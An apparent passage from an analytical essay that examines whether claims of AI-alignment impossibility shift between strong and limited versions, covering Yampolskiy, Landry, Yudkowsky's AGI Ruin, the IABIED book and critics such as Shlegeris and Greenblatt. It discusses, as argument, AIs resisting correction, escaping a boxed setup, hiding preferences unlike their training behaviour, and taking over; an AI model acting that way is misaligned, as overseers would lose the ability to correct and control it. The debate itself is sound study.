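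*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents a different theorem, that for any checker there is some truth it cannot verify. One version covers an ideal AI system, and another covers a real one that can take in only a limited amount of text. The theorem doesn't establish that all checkers miss the same truth, so a second checker might verify what the first could not. According to the paper, the result limits AI systems much as it limits humans, and doesn't stop them from making new discoveries.

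*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five barriers to alignment, including "can't find it" and "can't check it". One of its theorems is that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, so a policy chosen at random would have zero probability of being safe. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people find them easily because they don't choose at random. Another theorem is that no alignment technique works for every system, but developers could still use different techniques for different systems. The barriers to checking and learning are more relevant to careful designers, who need to know that they have found a safe policy.

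Other results are explicitly about current methods. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses training that preserves a language model's "support", the set of outputs it gives a nonzero probability. Such training can make a harmful output rarer but cannot rule it out. The paper also studies the limits of filters that screen prompts and answers with limited computing power. Companies use both in the systems they now deploy, so the results are evidence for a method-bound claim in which C is this kind of training and filtering.

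*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) makes the boldest claim of these papers, that its impossibility result extends to "any computational approach to AI safety" and cannot be avoided. If that were right, the structural claim would hold for anything that runs on a computer. But universal approximation is normally a property of a family of networks, which contains arbitrarily close approximations to every function in a wide class. A single trained network computes only one function, which may be harmless, so proving that the family contains dangerous networks wouldn't show that every network in it is dangerous.

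People who accept an impossibility result can disagree about what to do next. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) calls perfect alignment unattainable and proposes a population of competing AIs with partly overlapping goals. Yampolskiy thinks several AIs would be harder to make safe than one.

### Ellen and Landry on self-sustaining machines

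Ellen's minimum standard for an aligned AGI is that people can control its parts, even as these change, so that with some guaranteed high probability their effects don't cause human extinction. This is close to the low bar that most people in the debate use, so a proof that it can't be met would be more damaging than a proof that 100 per cent safety is impossible.

The argument comes from Landry, whom Ellen credits with all the technical reasoning in the essay *The Control Problem*. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for lay readers, calls any external alignment of AGI "strictly impossible" in the long term. The theory's name is substrate-needs convergence, and it goes roughly like this:

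1. An AGI in the relevant sense is a network of artificial parts that can keep going without humans. It includes the mines, factories and power supplies that maintain it.
2. These parts affect their surroundings in more ways than any built-in control system can detect, predict and correct.
3. Some of the effects happen to help the parts last longer or multiply. Parts that have such effects become more common, whether or not anyone planned it.
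4. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example. Over time the machines change the environment to suit themselves, until humans can no longer survive in it.

The argument doesn't assume that the machines want any of this. When a commenter described their physical needs as a "motive", Ellen objected that dinosaurs didn't grow feathers in order to fly. Giving the first AGI good goals therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because selection would eventually favour parts that behave differently. Even if the first critical try went well, humans would still die later. One lasting success would refute the theory, but people would have to build AGI to observe it.

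The argument depends mostly on its second step. Every control system misses some effects, and usually this doesn't matter. For the theory to hold, the lethal effects in particular must escape correction, and keep escaping it however capable the controllers become.

The same commenter pressed this point in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, asking why parents can toilet-train an infant if nobody could persuade a civilization of machines to stay off the Earth. Ellen replied that infants depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, that an AGI would not depend on humans in this way, and that some machines in a large population would always remain on Earth. The commenter answered that alignment research tries to design into machines what evolution gave infants, and that a superhumanly robust design might make failures so rare that nobody should expect one even over geological time.

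Ellen agreed that this was the aim, but said the question was whether engineers could build in constraints that would still hold after the machinery became self-sufficient and began to change itself. This describes the disagreement fairly, but leaves open what the theory was supposed to have settled. The commenter then cited India's cows, which humans have long refrained from eating despite being more intelligent. Ellen thought such examples left out essential parts of the argument, and asked for a step-by-step criticism of its premises.

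The theory's definitions also exclude some counterexamples. In a comment under *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen considers an AGI that moves into something like living tissue, which would not need the conditions hardware needs. Ellen answers that it would no longer be artificial, and that the argument is about artificial general intelligence "as defined". She also doubts that such a system would have the general abilities people expect. The reply is consistent, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence made of living tissue could be safe.

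### What "solvable in principle" means

Researchers often say that alignment is "solvable in principle". Ellen complains that they usually say so in one confident sentence, supported by at most a loose analogy, such as that humans can align with other humans. Ellen asked people on a forum who make this claim what they mean by each word.

One person answered that something is possible in principle if it exists in the space of possible mathematical things, whether or not humans can find it. Another took "possible in principle" to mean that alignment is solved in at least one world that doesn't break the laws of logic. In this person's example, people would have solved alignment only if nobody had assassinated Abraham Lincoln in 1865. Alignment would then be solvable in principle, although nobody in our world could ever solve it. Ellen asked whether this meant that some physically possible arrangement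 of atoms would be an aligned AGI, even if people could never reach it. The second person roughly agreed, but preferred "logically possible" to "physically possible".

| Sense of "solvable" | What it requires | What it means for the pessimistic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | An aligned superintelligence involves no contradiction | Very little; in a world with different physics, even perpetual motion might be possible |
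| Physically possible | The laws of nature allow an aligned superintelligence to exist | The structural claim can survive only if nobody could ever find out how to build one |
| Reachable from here | People starting from today could find a method that works | The structural claim is false, but the method might still come too late |

Yampolskiy's comparison of alignment with perpetual motion is about what the actual world allows, so an optimist can't answer it by showing only that alignment is logically possible. Yudkowsky's textbook from the future also requires much more than logical possibility, since people in our world would have to be able to discover what is in it.

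Ellen's essay opens with two remarks by Yudkowsky. The first, from 2008, warns against snap judgements by saying that a problem which seems impossible may seem less so after a year or five of study. The second, from 2022, is the disclaimer in *AGI Ruin*, which is about what people are on course to achieve. Ellen suggests that, read together, they show either that researchers made real progress or that they kept uncovering new sub-problems they could only partly solve. But the remarks are about different things, so someone could believe both without having changed their mind about whether a solution exists.

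### How they answer when pressed

On Into the Impossible, Keating raised physicist David Deutsch's view that humans can in principle explain anything, including how to control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy answered that an average human with pencil, paper and infinite time could probably figure everything out, but that in practice people have limited time and small brains, and nobody could check a proof a billion pages long. He thus retreated from claiming that control is impossible in principle, but not as far as claiming only that it won't be solved in time. A few more decades of research wouldn't give people bigger brains, so he could still think that control will never be possible in practice.

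Keating also asked about Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Yampolskiy said that his survey lists about fifty impossibility results and that none of them is crucial, so disproving one wouldn't change the argument. That is a reasonable defense of a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence. But proofs of fifty narrower claims don't combine into a proof that nobody can align a superintelligence, which would be enough on its own if it were valid.

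At other points in the interview he argues that nobody has shown how to control superintelligence. He says that no one has published a paper or patented a mechanism for doing so, and he allows that he may be wrong and that somebody may "discover something really cool" next year. He asks for a moratorium until someone solves control, and points out that it becomes a permanent ban if he is right that control is unsolvable. This is a sensible policy for someone who is not certain that control is impossible, because it works whether or not he is right. The lack of a published method is strong evidence about the state of the field in 2026 but weak evidence about what people could ever do. In *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, another episode of Into the Impossible, he again makes a claim about the present, saying that people have zero ability to predict, explain or control these systems.

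The commenter who had asked about toilet training concluded that Ellen's points showed "practical unsolvability" at best, not that alignment was impossible in principle. Without giving up the stronger claim, Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. That is right about restrictions now, but practical unsolvability gives less support to the conclusion in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, that the only way to be safe from AGI is never to build it.

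In June 2025 Yampolskiy and Landry were on the programme of the *Limits to Control Workshop* in Louisville, which Ellen helped to organize. One of its aims was to find viable directions for control research. The workshop's announcement presents the idea that people can keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI as a hypothesis to investigate. This is more open than "strictly impossible", as one would expect from an invitation to researchers who may disagree.

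Yampolskiy was firmer in an interview with Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification (2026), recorded on 1 September. He called his conclusion an impossibility result and said that a pause was not enough and the ban had to be permanent. When Hagens asked about his estimate of a 99 per cent chance of extinction, Yampolskiy said that the exact number of nines meant nothing, since it only expressed the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence. He added that anyone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would say zero. Later he said he doubted that people would get a friendly superintelligence "with methods we're currently using". This is consistent with the structural claim, but someone who heard only that sentence could not tell that he was ruling out every other method too.

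## Where the wording shifts in texts and debates

Two statements by the same pessimist can seem contradictory but be compatible, so each pair needs checking before anyone calls it drift. A pair is drift if the speaker makes a strong claim and a limited claim about the same subject, relies on the strong one in the argument, and doesn't acknowledge the change. It is shortening if the speaker leaves out a condition that readers can easily find and the argument doesn't depend on the omission. It is consistent if the statements concern different subjects or the speaker explains the difference. Some pairs remain unclear. People can drift by accident, so calling it drift doesn't imply dishonesty.

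### From a strong claim to a limited one

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that he considers it too difficult to obtain, "by any strategy whatsoever", a significant chance that anyone survives. The quoted phrase is the most sweeping in the text, but in the next paragraph he denies that any of this is about impossibility in principle. MIRI's 2025 version keeps the two passages together.

The word "difficult" limits Yudkowsky's claim that saving anyone by "any strategy" is too difficult, because a task is always difficult for somebody. A mountain can be too difficult for every team now at its foot, by any route, and still be climbable. The phrase "any strategy" does not limit the claim, since it means that every strategy is too difficult. This holds even though Yudkowsky calls himself "cause-agnostic" about methods, meaning that he would accept survivors however people got them. Two paragraphs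 earlier, he explains that he means difficult in practice, with the techniques people actually have. He states this limit both before and after the strong phrase, so the two statements are consistent.

Yudkowsky made a comparison similar to Yampolskiy's between alignment and perpetual motion in a debate with George Hotz, a hacker and entrepreneur. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) dates the recording to 15 August 2023. In a closing passage that one listener transcribed, Yudkowsky says that inventors of perpetual motion machines keep complicating their designs until they "can no longer see the flaw in their own invention". The principle that rules out all such machines is much simpler than the machines.

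Listeners disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant. One summarized his view as being that aligning a superintelligence with human needs is as unsolvable as perpetual motion. This confused another listener, because Yudkowsky had said many times that alignment was merely hard. The first listener then posted the transcript and underlined the parts where he seemed to call it impossible. Someone else suggested that he thought an aligned superintelligence was possible but extremely difficult, and nearly impossible to reach from modern neural networks.

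The transcript doesn't exactly support any of these readings, because the comparison is about something else. Yudkowsky asks his audience to imagine very smart systems, none of which wants humanity to survive, and people who try to stay in control by playing them off against each other. However clever the scheme, humans don't get a good outcome, because none of the systems wants one for them. The argument assumes that nobody has aligned these systems. Yudkowsky does say in passing that the humans "can't actually shape" the systems' goals, without mentioning a method or a date, and a listener who heard only that passage could reasonably take it as the structural claim.

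He had rejected that claim earlier in the debate. According to another listener's detailed notes, he said about 82 minutes in that a superintelligence could of course solve alignment and that the problem wasn't impossible. This doesn't show that humans could solve it, but it contradicts the claim that no method exists. His two statements are consistent, and the listeners who heard "impossible" misunderstood a comparison about balancing unaligned machines.

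The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, covers only AI built with something like current techniques and current understanding. Another sentence in the book is harder to reconcile with that limit. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique by three founders of the labour-automation company Mechanize, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

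Taken literally, "no matter how it was trained" covers every training method anyone will ever invent, including any in Yudkowsky's textbook from the future. This widens the claim from techniques like today's to training in general. It is still narrower than the structural claim, because it doesn't cover an AI that engineers program directly instead of training.

The evidence about what the phrase means is mixed. Barnett and colleagues quote it after an ellipsis, so their quotation doesn't show which AI systems the two authors had just been discussing. The words before the ellipsis are about what "programmers and AI executives" imagine they are commanding, which suggests today's companies. Barnett and colleagues, although hostile to the book, also read it this way. Straight after the quotation, they describe the argument as fundamentally about existing training methods.

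However, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, a page on the book's website about why an AI might not pursue the goals its training aimed at, supports the wide version. It gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might like approving looks, or bright colours, or have a mixture of preferences that happen to produce a red barn. Its behaviour in training doesn't reveal which preferences it has, and different ones could lead to very different results if it became much smarter. This argument applies to any method that selects an AI by its behaviour, whether or not the method resembles today's. So Yudkowsky and Soares may have meant the wide version, but their thesis needs only the narrow one. This pair is unclear, and the surrounding page of the book might settle it.

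Another shift, from impossibility to the burden of proof, appears in the forum thread that announced the book. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI staff member, wrote there that the claim "is not 'impossible/hopeless'" but that developers "haven't even begun to make a case" that would convince someone who was paying attention.

The exchange began when someone asked why the book compares AI training to natural selection, when developers shape their systems deliberately, as breeders do. Sabien answered that selection controls only the traits it acts on. Tigers' prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing in the tigers' environment penalized a bright orange coat that humans notice immediately. Another participant replied that neural networks favour simple functions, so training may be very unlikely to produce strange AIs even if many of them could pass the same tests. Sabien's remark about the burden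 of proof was part of his answer. He later said that he was slightly less confident in his original argument, though he still believed it.

"Nobody has shown that this is safe" is a good reason not to build something, but it isn't a forecast and doesn't by itself support "everyone dies", since an untested bridge may still hold. Sabien does accept that conclusion, as he calls the book's position his own on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he needs other arguments for it. His statement is the kind of declared common doctrine that Shackel's motte-and-bailey requires. However, Sabien said which claim he was making and had not called alignment impossible earlier in the exchange, so his two claims are consistent.

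Two other forum users had a blunter version of the same exchange, in which one said the other's hope had a "zero percent chance" of coming true. When asked what exactly was impossible, the pessimist said it was finding adequate values and instilling them in a superintelligence in a way that a capable researcher couldn't easily fault. The pessimist added that no proposed plan came close, but the failings of existing plans don't justify putting the chance at zero.

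When asked for reasons, the pessimist cited basically everyone at MIRI, Yampolskiy and a dozen other people. But Yampolskiy argues for the structural claim and MIRI's Yudkowsky explicitly declines to, so they can't both be authorities for it. The pessimist may have used "impossible" loosely throughout. They explained the word by comparing relying on a solution to alignment with relying on a proof that P = NP. Most experts expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it, so this case is also unclear.

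### From a limited claim to a strong one

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful developers held back together, this "just delays" the deadline. By writing "just", he seems to dismiss the delay, but someone who thinks alignment will fail for lack of time should want it.

In context, Yudkowsky is answering people who think humanity can simply decide not to build AGI, and he makes an exception for a worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. MIRI's later policy is consistent with that exception. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments don't halt development. Yudkowsky openly doubts that extra years would be enough because, he says, there is only one critical try.

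In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says that alignment learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones, and adds in brackets that something similar probably holds for other paradigms. This extends the claim beyond current techniques, but he marks the extension as a guess and gives a reason for it. He is describing something every method would have to do, not claiming that no method could do it, so this pair is consistent too.

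Two other items in the list are harder to classify. In point 24, Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment that he calls "unsolvable" for different reasons. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and he says only that this is out of reach on the first try. The second is to build an AI that doesn't share human goals but lets people correct it. He thinks this "looks unworkable" because almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist correction. He compares it to teaching a system the general principles of arithmetic and expecting it to say, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555.

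The arithmetic comparison includes no reference to a deadline, a first try or current methods. If the conflict between intelligence and correction is as deep as the comparison implies, another hundred years of research wouldn't remove it. The disclaimer applies to every difficulty on the list, so a careful reader can add "for us, on the first try" to "unsolvable". But the disclaimer comes more than twenty points earlier, and the reason given for the second approach is general. Yudkowsky doesn't need the stronger word to conclude that humanity is off course, which counts against calling this drift. It is unclear whether the passage shows drift, but it is the best starting point for a critic looking for drift in *AGI Ruin*.

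Point 22 is in tension with the metaphor of the textbook from the future, which contains "all of the simple ideas" that work. In point 22, Yudkowsky says that general intelligence has a relatively simple core that training can find, but that alignment has no similar core, "especially not one" that gradient descent would easily find. The two passages are consistent if the textbook contains simple tricks for engineers and the missing core is a pattern that training would find without help. But the word "especially" suggests he is denying more than that training would easily find such a core. The text doesn't make clear how much more, so readers can't tell whether the passages conflict.

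His forecasts have also changed in scope. In early 2023, according to a critic who wrote a long reply to the interview, Yudkowsky said on the podcast Bankless that current techniques might not scale to AGI. He expected that the money going into the field might lead to something else that did, and that the world would end shortly afterwards. By the debate with Hotz that August, his default expectation was that systems like today's language models would become able to rewrite themselves, though he was uncertain. The 2025 thesis covers only what people build with "anything remotely like" current techniques. The Bankless forecast was therefore wider, unless that phrase includes methods nobody had found yet. Language models improved a great deal in those years, which may be a reason to adjust a forecast, but it is unclear whether the change in wording reflects a change of mind.

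Sabien gives a different account of this history. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum said that MIRI should explain why deep learning didn't change its view, he replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. As Sabien understands the argument, a system capable enough to end all wars and take people to the stars would be "very, very, very hard to make safe". He says this applies to both deep learning and symbolic AI (programs made of explicit rules), but that deep learning makes things worse because nobody understands the systems it produces.

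Sabien's answer responds to a question about one method with an obstacle that applies to all of them, which is the move critics complain about. But his broader claim is also weaker. He agrees with the book that everyone dies if AI is built with present techniques and understanding, whereas he claims only that alignment would be very difficult across all architectures, and allows that some particular one might make it reliably possible. He explains both claims, so his view is consistent. His answer also shows that a MIRI employee thinks the cases outside the book's thesis would still be very dangerous.

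Interviews could be a better test, because an interviewer can ask what would happen with another fifty years or a completely different method. On Clearer Thinking in 2025, host Spencer Greenberg asked Soares why the helpfulness of chatbots shouldn't give people hope. Soares replied with the book's analogy to human evolution. This isn't a shift from limited to strong, because Greenberg had asked about existing systems and an argument about training is a relevant reply. In his 2026 interview with Keating, Yampolskiy answered a question about what humans can explain in principle by citing small brains and limited time, which is a shift from strong to limited.

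In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz said that slower progress mattered because it would give people time to solve alignment. According to the listener's notes, Yudkowsky laughed and said that progress wouldn't be that slow, and that he had seen the people working on the problem and they weren't going to solve it. He didn't bring up a general obstacle to alignment, although Hotz had given him an obvious opportunity to do so.

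### A pessimist about progress who said "solvable"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, distinguished between the claims in a 2023 essay. He argued that alignment research was not on track and that existing techniques would probably fail for superhuman systems, but that the problem was solvable.

He used staffing numbers to argue that research was not on track. He accepted an estimate of about 300 full-time researchers on the safety of advanced AI, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more in machine learning as a whole. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 employees were on the team working on aligning superhuman systems. He wrote that humanity would be in a lot of trouble if superintelligence came soon and people didn't get their act together.

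Aschenbrenner objected that existing techniques depend on human supervision. Suppose an AI proposes a complicated plan for running a business, along with a lot of code. If the owner can't follow the plan, they can't tell whether it breaks the law, and so they can't train the AI not to break it. This claim is method-bound because it covers only methods that need humans to judge the results. It leaves room for other methods, and Aschenbrenner was excited by early work on detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgement.

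He moved from "solvable" to optimism because he expected society to react to AI as it had to covid in early 2020, late but with enormous force, and thought a large effort by the best machine-learning researchers could succeed. Without that effort, his own argument leads to a much gloomier forecast. He gave less support for solvability itself. He said the lack of progress so far was almost no evidence against it, because the same amount of effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. That is fair, but a problem few people have tried to solve may still have no solution.

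Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky agreed more about what is possible than their tone suggests. Both declined to call alignment impossible, Yudkowsky in his disclaimer, and both thought that research was badly off course. They disagreed about whether society would respond in time and how much people could learn from experiments on weaker systems.

One of the clearest cases of drift is in a reply to Aschenbrenner's essay. The commenter argued that aligning AI with humanity or sentient life in general is "simply not possible", because people, companies, nations and animal species have conflicting interests. The commenter later asked readers to take seriously the possibility that alignment "might not be solvable", then put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it is solvable, because they had seen no coherent argument for that.

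The commenter used the strong claim to reject Aschenbrenner's central premise, then based the practical advice on the weaker claims without acknowledging the shift. The advice was to put much more effort into slowing or stopping AI development, at least for a while. Uncertainty about alignment is enough to support that, so the shift did little to weaken the advice. It did more to weaken the case against "solvable", because conflicts between human interests don't show that nobody could build an AI that spares humanity. Another reader pointed this out and said that an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans.

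### Optimists who do the same

Hotz's statements in the 2023 debate also conflict. About 43 minutes in, according to the listener's notes, he argued that slow progress would give people time to solve alignment. About 40 minutes later he asked whether humanity would be fine if alignment had no solution, and said he thought it probably had none. He reasoned that superintelligences unable to align one another couldn't cooperate, so they would fight each other instead of uniting against humans.

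Hotz used both statements to argue against alarm, but extra time can't help solve a problem that has no solution. He could have presented them as alternatives: if alignment is solvable, time will help, and if it isn't, the machines will be too divided to win. He would then have had to defend both claims. The notes contain no such explanation, so this is drift, though notes on a fast live debate may have missed a qualification.

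Barnett and colleagues present a more careful argument with a similar weak point. They argue against the idea of a single critical try, saying that AI systems will pass through a long stage in which they can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't wipe out humanity. They then say real-world evidence already shows that people can make AIs safer through repeated adjustment, because language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

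The evidence is about chatbots, but the conclusion has to cover machines that could defeat humanity, and the word "AIs" refers to both. The long middle stage connects the two, and Barnett and colleagues support it with comparisons to companies and genetically enhanced humans. The progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is relevant if they are right about that stage, but otherwise it is weak evidence about whether alignment will be ready in time. This case is unclear because they argue for the connection but present the conclusion as already known.

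In the forum exchange about impossibility, the hopeful participant replied that alignment was "just a hard problem" and that revolutionary advances do happen, sometimes from very simple insights. This is an adequate answer to "impossible", but not to the complaint that no existing plan comes close, because a possible breakthrough may still come too late. The participant, however, was making only the modest and consistent claim that hope for a scientific breakthrough was as reasonable as the other person's hope for a political one.

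| Date | Speaker | Stronger wording | More limited wording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | Survival is too difficult "by any strategy whatsoever" | Nothing here is impossible in principle | Consistent |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | A joint halt "just delays" the deadline | The problem is too hard to solve in time | Consistent |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | An obstacle seems to hold outside today's paradigm | The obstacle holds within today's paradigm | Consistent |
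| 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | Both approaches to alignment are "unsolvable" | Nothing here is impossible in principle | Unclear |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | Alignment has no simple core | A future textbook would contain simple ideas that work | Unclear |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky, debate with Hotz | A good outcome is like perpetual motion | Alignment isn't impossible | Consistent |
| 2023 | Hotz, same debate | Alignment probably has no solution | More time would let people solve it | Drift |
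| 2023 | Commenter on Aschenbrenner | Alignment is "simply not possible" | Alignment "might not be solvable" | Drift |
| 2023 and 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bankless and the book | Whatever method reaches AGI will end the world | Anything like current techniques will | Unclear |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, the book | Misaligned "no matter how it was trained" | Misaligned if built with anything like current techniques | Unclear |
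| 2025 | Sabien, announcement thread | Everyone dies (the book's conclusion, which he endorses) | Nobody has made a convincing case for safety | Consistent |
| 2025 | Sabien, Effective Altruism Forum | The difficulty exists for every architecture | Everyone dies if people use current techniques | Consistent |
| 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | Repeated adjustment can make AIs safe, including very powerful ones | Today's models have become more controllable | Unclear |

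### Innocent explanations

Sabien offers one explanation for why pessimists discuss methods that nobody uses. People used to assume that any competent laboratory would keep a dangerous AI disconnected from the internet, with a few trusted employees passing messages to and from it. MIRI replied that a sufficiently capable system could escape even then. It was arguing that even the safest arrangement would fail, not predicting that anyone would use it. When developers later began routinely connecting their systems to the internet, some critics nevertheless concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how AI would develop. Similarly, a pessimist who says that alignment would be hard even with a fully understood program may only be strengthening the case against programs nobody understands.

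Shortening explains other apparent changes. *The title is reasonable*, which defends the book, quotes the full thesis and soon shortens it to "if you build it, everyone dies". Here "it" means an AI able to defeat humanity, and the short version drops the condition about methods. This would mislead only someone who hadn't read the earlier part of the passage. In the announcement thread, a MIRI employee said simple wording served their main aim for the moment, which was to scare policymakers and the public productively. That aim is understandable for someone who expects extinction, but it gives critics a reason to check what the simple version leaves out.

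Readers, hostile or not, also change the claim. *IABIED Book Review* introduces the thesis as being about superintelligence built "in the near future", although the sentence it quotes has a condition about methods and no date. One critical blogger presented the book as arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds "AI", which leaves out both the condition and superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues first describe the condition about current methods accurately, but by the end they attack the conclusion that AI "will inevitably kill all humans with very high probability". A critic who has lost track of the condition may think the book's defenders are retreating when they mention it again.

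MIRI's defenders also misread a critic in the announcement thread, treating the point about simple functions as a case for optimism. The participant who raised it had to explain that aligning a superintelligence wasn't easy and that people might well die anyway. The objection was to one argument for that conclusion. Critics sometimes make a similar mistake when they treat an argument about current techniques as a claim that alignment is impossible.

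These explanations don't cover every case. "Unsolvable" in point 24 is Yudkowsky's own word in a text he had time to revise, and MIRI's 2025 version keeps it. A stricter reader could call that pair drift, and could also call "no matter how it was trained" drift if nothing else on that page of the book limits the phrase.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of such shifts. Barnett and colleagues allege that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each new piece of evidence by saying that their theories were always compatible with it, but Barnett and colleagues don't count the instances. Pairs of statements that people noticed because they looked contradictory can't show how common such shifts are. A proper count would need texts and interviews chosen in advance, and several readers to classify the statements without knowing who made them. It would also need to examine optimists' statements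 in the same way.

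## The charge that pessimists prove one claim and conclude another

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to general readers but rejects its conclusion. In 2025 he wrote that the book alternates between its full thesis, which covers only AI built with anything like current techniques, and the unqualified claim in its title. He is quite sympathetic to the full thesis but has "a huge problem" with switching between the two.

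He doesn't list the passages that drop the condition, though "no matter how it was trained" is an obvious candidate. But his objection doesn't depend on any one sentence, because the book forecasts what will happen when people build superintelligence, and by then they may be using other techniques.

### Shlegeris's two arguments

Shlegeris sees two ways to get from the qualified thesis to the unqualified one. Each needs a bridging premise, an extra assumption that closes the gap. The first argument goes:

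1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world that looked like today's, everyone would die.
2. People will in fact build superintelligence in a world very similar to today's.
3. Therefore, everyone will die.

The second argument has the same starting point:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world that looked like today's, everyone would die.
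2. People might instead build it in a very different world. It might be several decades from now, fairly powerful AI might have been around for a while, and researchers might have far more experience of getting AIs to do things.
3. These differences don't matter for the outcome.
4. Therefore, everyone will die.

In the first argument, the bridging premise is step 2, which would be true if superintelligence came very soon or if weaker AIs had little effect on the world before it came. In the second argument, the bridging premise is step 3.

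When Shlegeris worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought they were making the first argument. He made it himself until he changed his mind about how suddenly AI would become superhuman. He now thinks they rely on the second, because they are agnostic about dates and don't want to argue that weaker AI will be unimportant. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay defending the book, supports this reading. It says the book's takeover story deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much, to show that the argument doesn't need a sudden leap. The essay responds to Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible* (2025), which reports that Yudkowsky also says the argument doesn't need one. Collier disagrees, because without some radical break between today's AI and superintelligence, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

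The first bridging premise is a forecast, so evidence about the pace of AI bears on it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports a conversation with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting gradual progress. Christiano reportedly now gives only a 40 per cent chance to a slow transition, in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is hearsay, but if he is right, the world may have changed less by the time superintelligence arrives, which would strengthen the first argument.

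The second premise widens the class of doomed methods from techniques like today's to whatever techniques people have when they build superintelligence. This is still weaker than the structural claim, because it covers only the techniques likely to be developed on the present course, not every technique people could ever develop. *AGI Ruin* makes a similar claim when it extends its list to other pathways that people could easily jump to. Anyone who asserts the premise needs to explain why decades of experience and help from powerful AIs would leave the outcome the same. Shlegeris complains that the book contains almost no discussion of this. He thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them.

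He would fully support a weaker claim that needs neither bridging premise. The claim is that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, the reasons for hope aren't airtight, and many of them depend on every company with dangerous models behaving competently, so people should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low.

### The exchange about motte-and-bailey

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood, made a similar charge in the comments on *The title is reasonable*, where Raemon had defended the book by stressing the conditions in its thesis. Greenblatt described the motte, the claim that is easier to defend, as saying that everyone would die if people built superintelligence by scaling up something like current methods without understanding them better. The bailey, the broader claim, was that everyone will die on the current trajectory if superintelligence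 is built, barring a miracle or a pause of more than about 15 years. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares clearly meant the broader claim and that Raemon was therefore defending a narrower one than the book makes.

Raemon replied that "my phrasing was kinda motte-and-bailey-ish", though not very. This conceded a fault in Raemon's own post, not in the book. Raemon then added a passage to the post about a reasonable reader who agrees that safety needs better understanding, expects a lot of progress by default, and disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much is enough.

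Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, denied that this was a classic motte-and-bailey, because in those cases the safe claim doesn't represent the bold one. His example was someone who argues that some god exists and then, once people accept that, makes extreme demands about their sex lives and money. He said the qualified thesis is close to the policy of shutting down AI development. He added that most people have no idea of the danger and would readily approve enormous training runs that would kill them. A commenter called speck1447 pointed out that Greenblatt had just explained why the safe claim was not representative in this case. Pace replied, "Yeah that's fair."

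Pace's original point still holds for anyone who proposes to build superintelligence now. It fails as a defence of the forecast, because whether the safe claim represents the bold one depends on how people are likely to build superintelligence. The safe claim is a good stand-in if nearly every likely route involves something like current techniques, but not if people will probably have moved on to other techniques by then. Pace's reply assumed an answer to the question Greenblatt had raised.

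Greenblatt's label of motte-and-bailey doesn't fit perfectly either. It requires someone to return to the broad claim after defending the narrow one, and Greenblatt didn't point to anyone in the exchange who had done so. Raemon defended the narrow claim, while Yudkowsky and Soares, on Greenblatt's reading, asserted the broad one. Under Shackel's definition, that is a motte-and-bailey only if all three have declared a common doctrine. Raemon says "I believe in the book" but is much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares, and explains that believing in it means thinking it worth supporting.

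### Whether "current techniques" includes help from earlier AIs

The argument about labels stems from a disagreement about a particular path to superintelligence. Greenblatt expects people to have huge amounts of labour from weaker AIs before anyone builds superintelligence, unless humans have already lost control, which he considers quite plausible. These AIs would do much of the research, and he thinks they would probably produce a very different kind of AI, though he doesn't claim that it would be safer.

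In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, he describes his hope that developers will use methods close to today's to align AIs slightly better than humans at safety research, then hand the research over to them. These AIs would align somewhat smarter successors, which would align their own successors, and so on, unless one of them finds a method that works at every level or gains more time to look for one.

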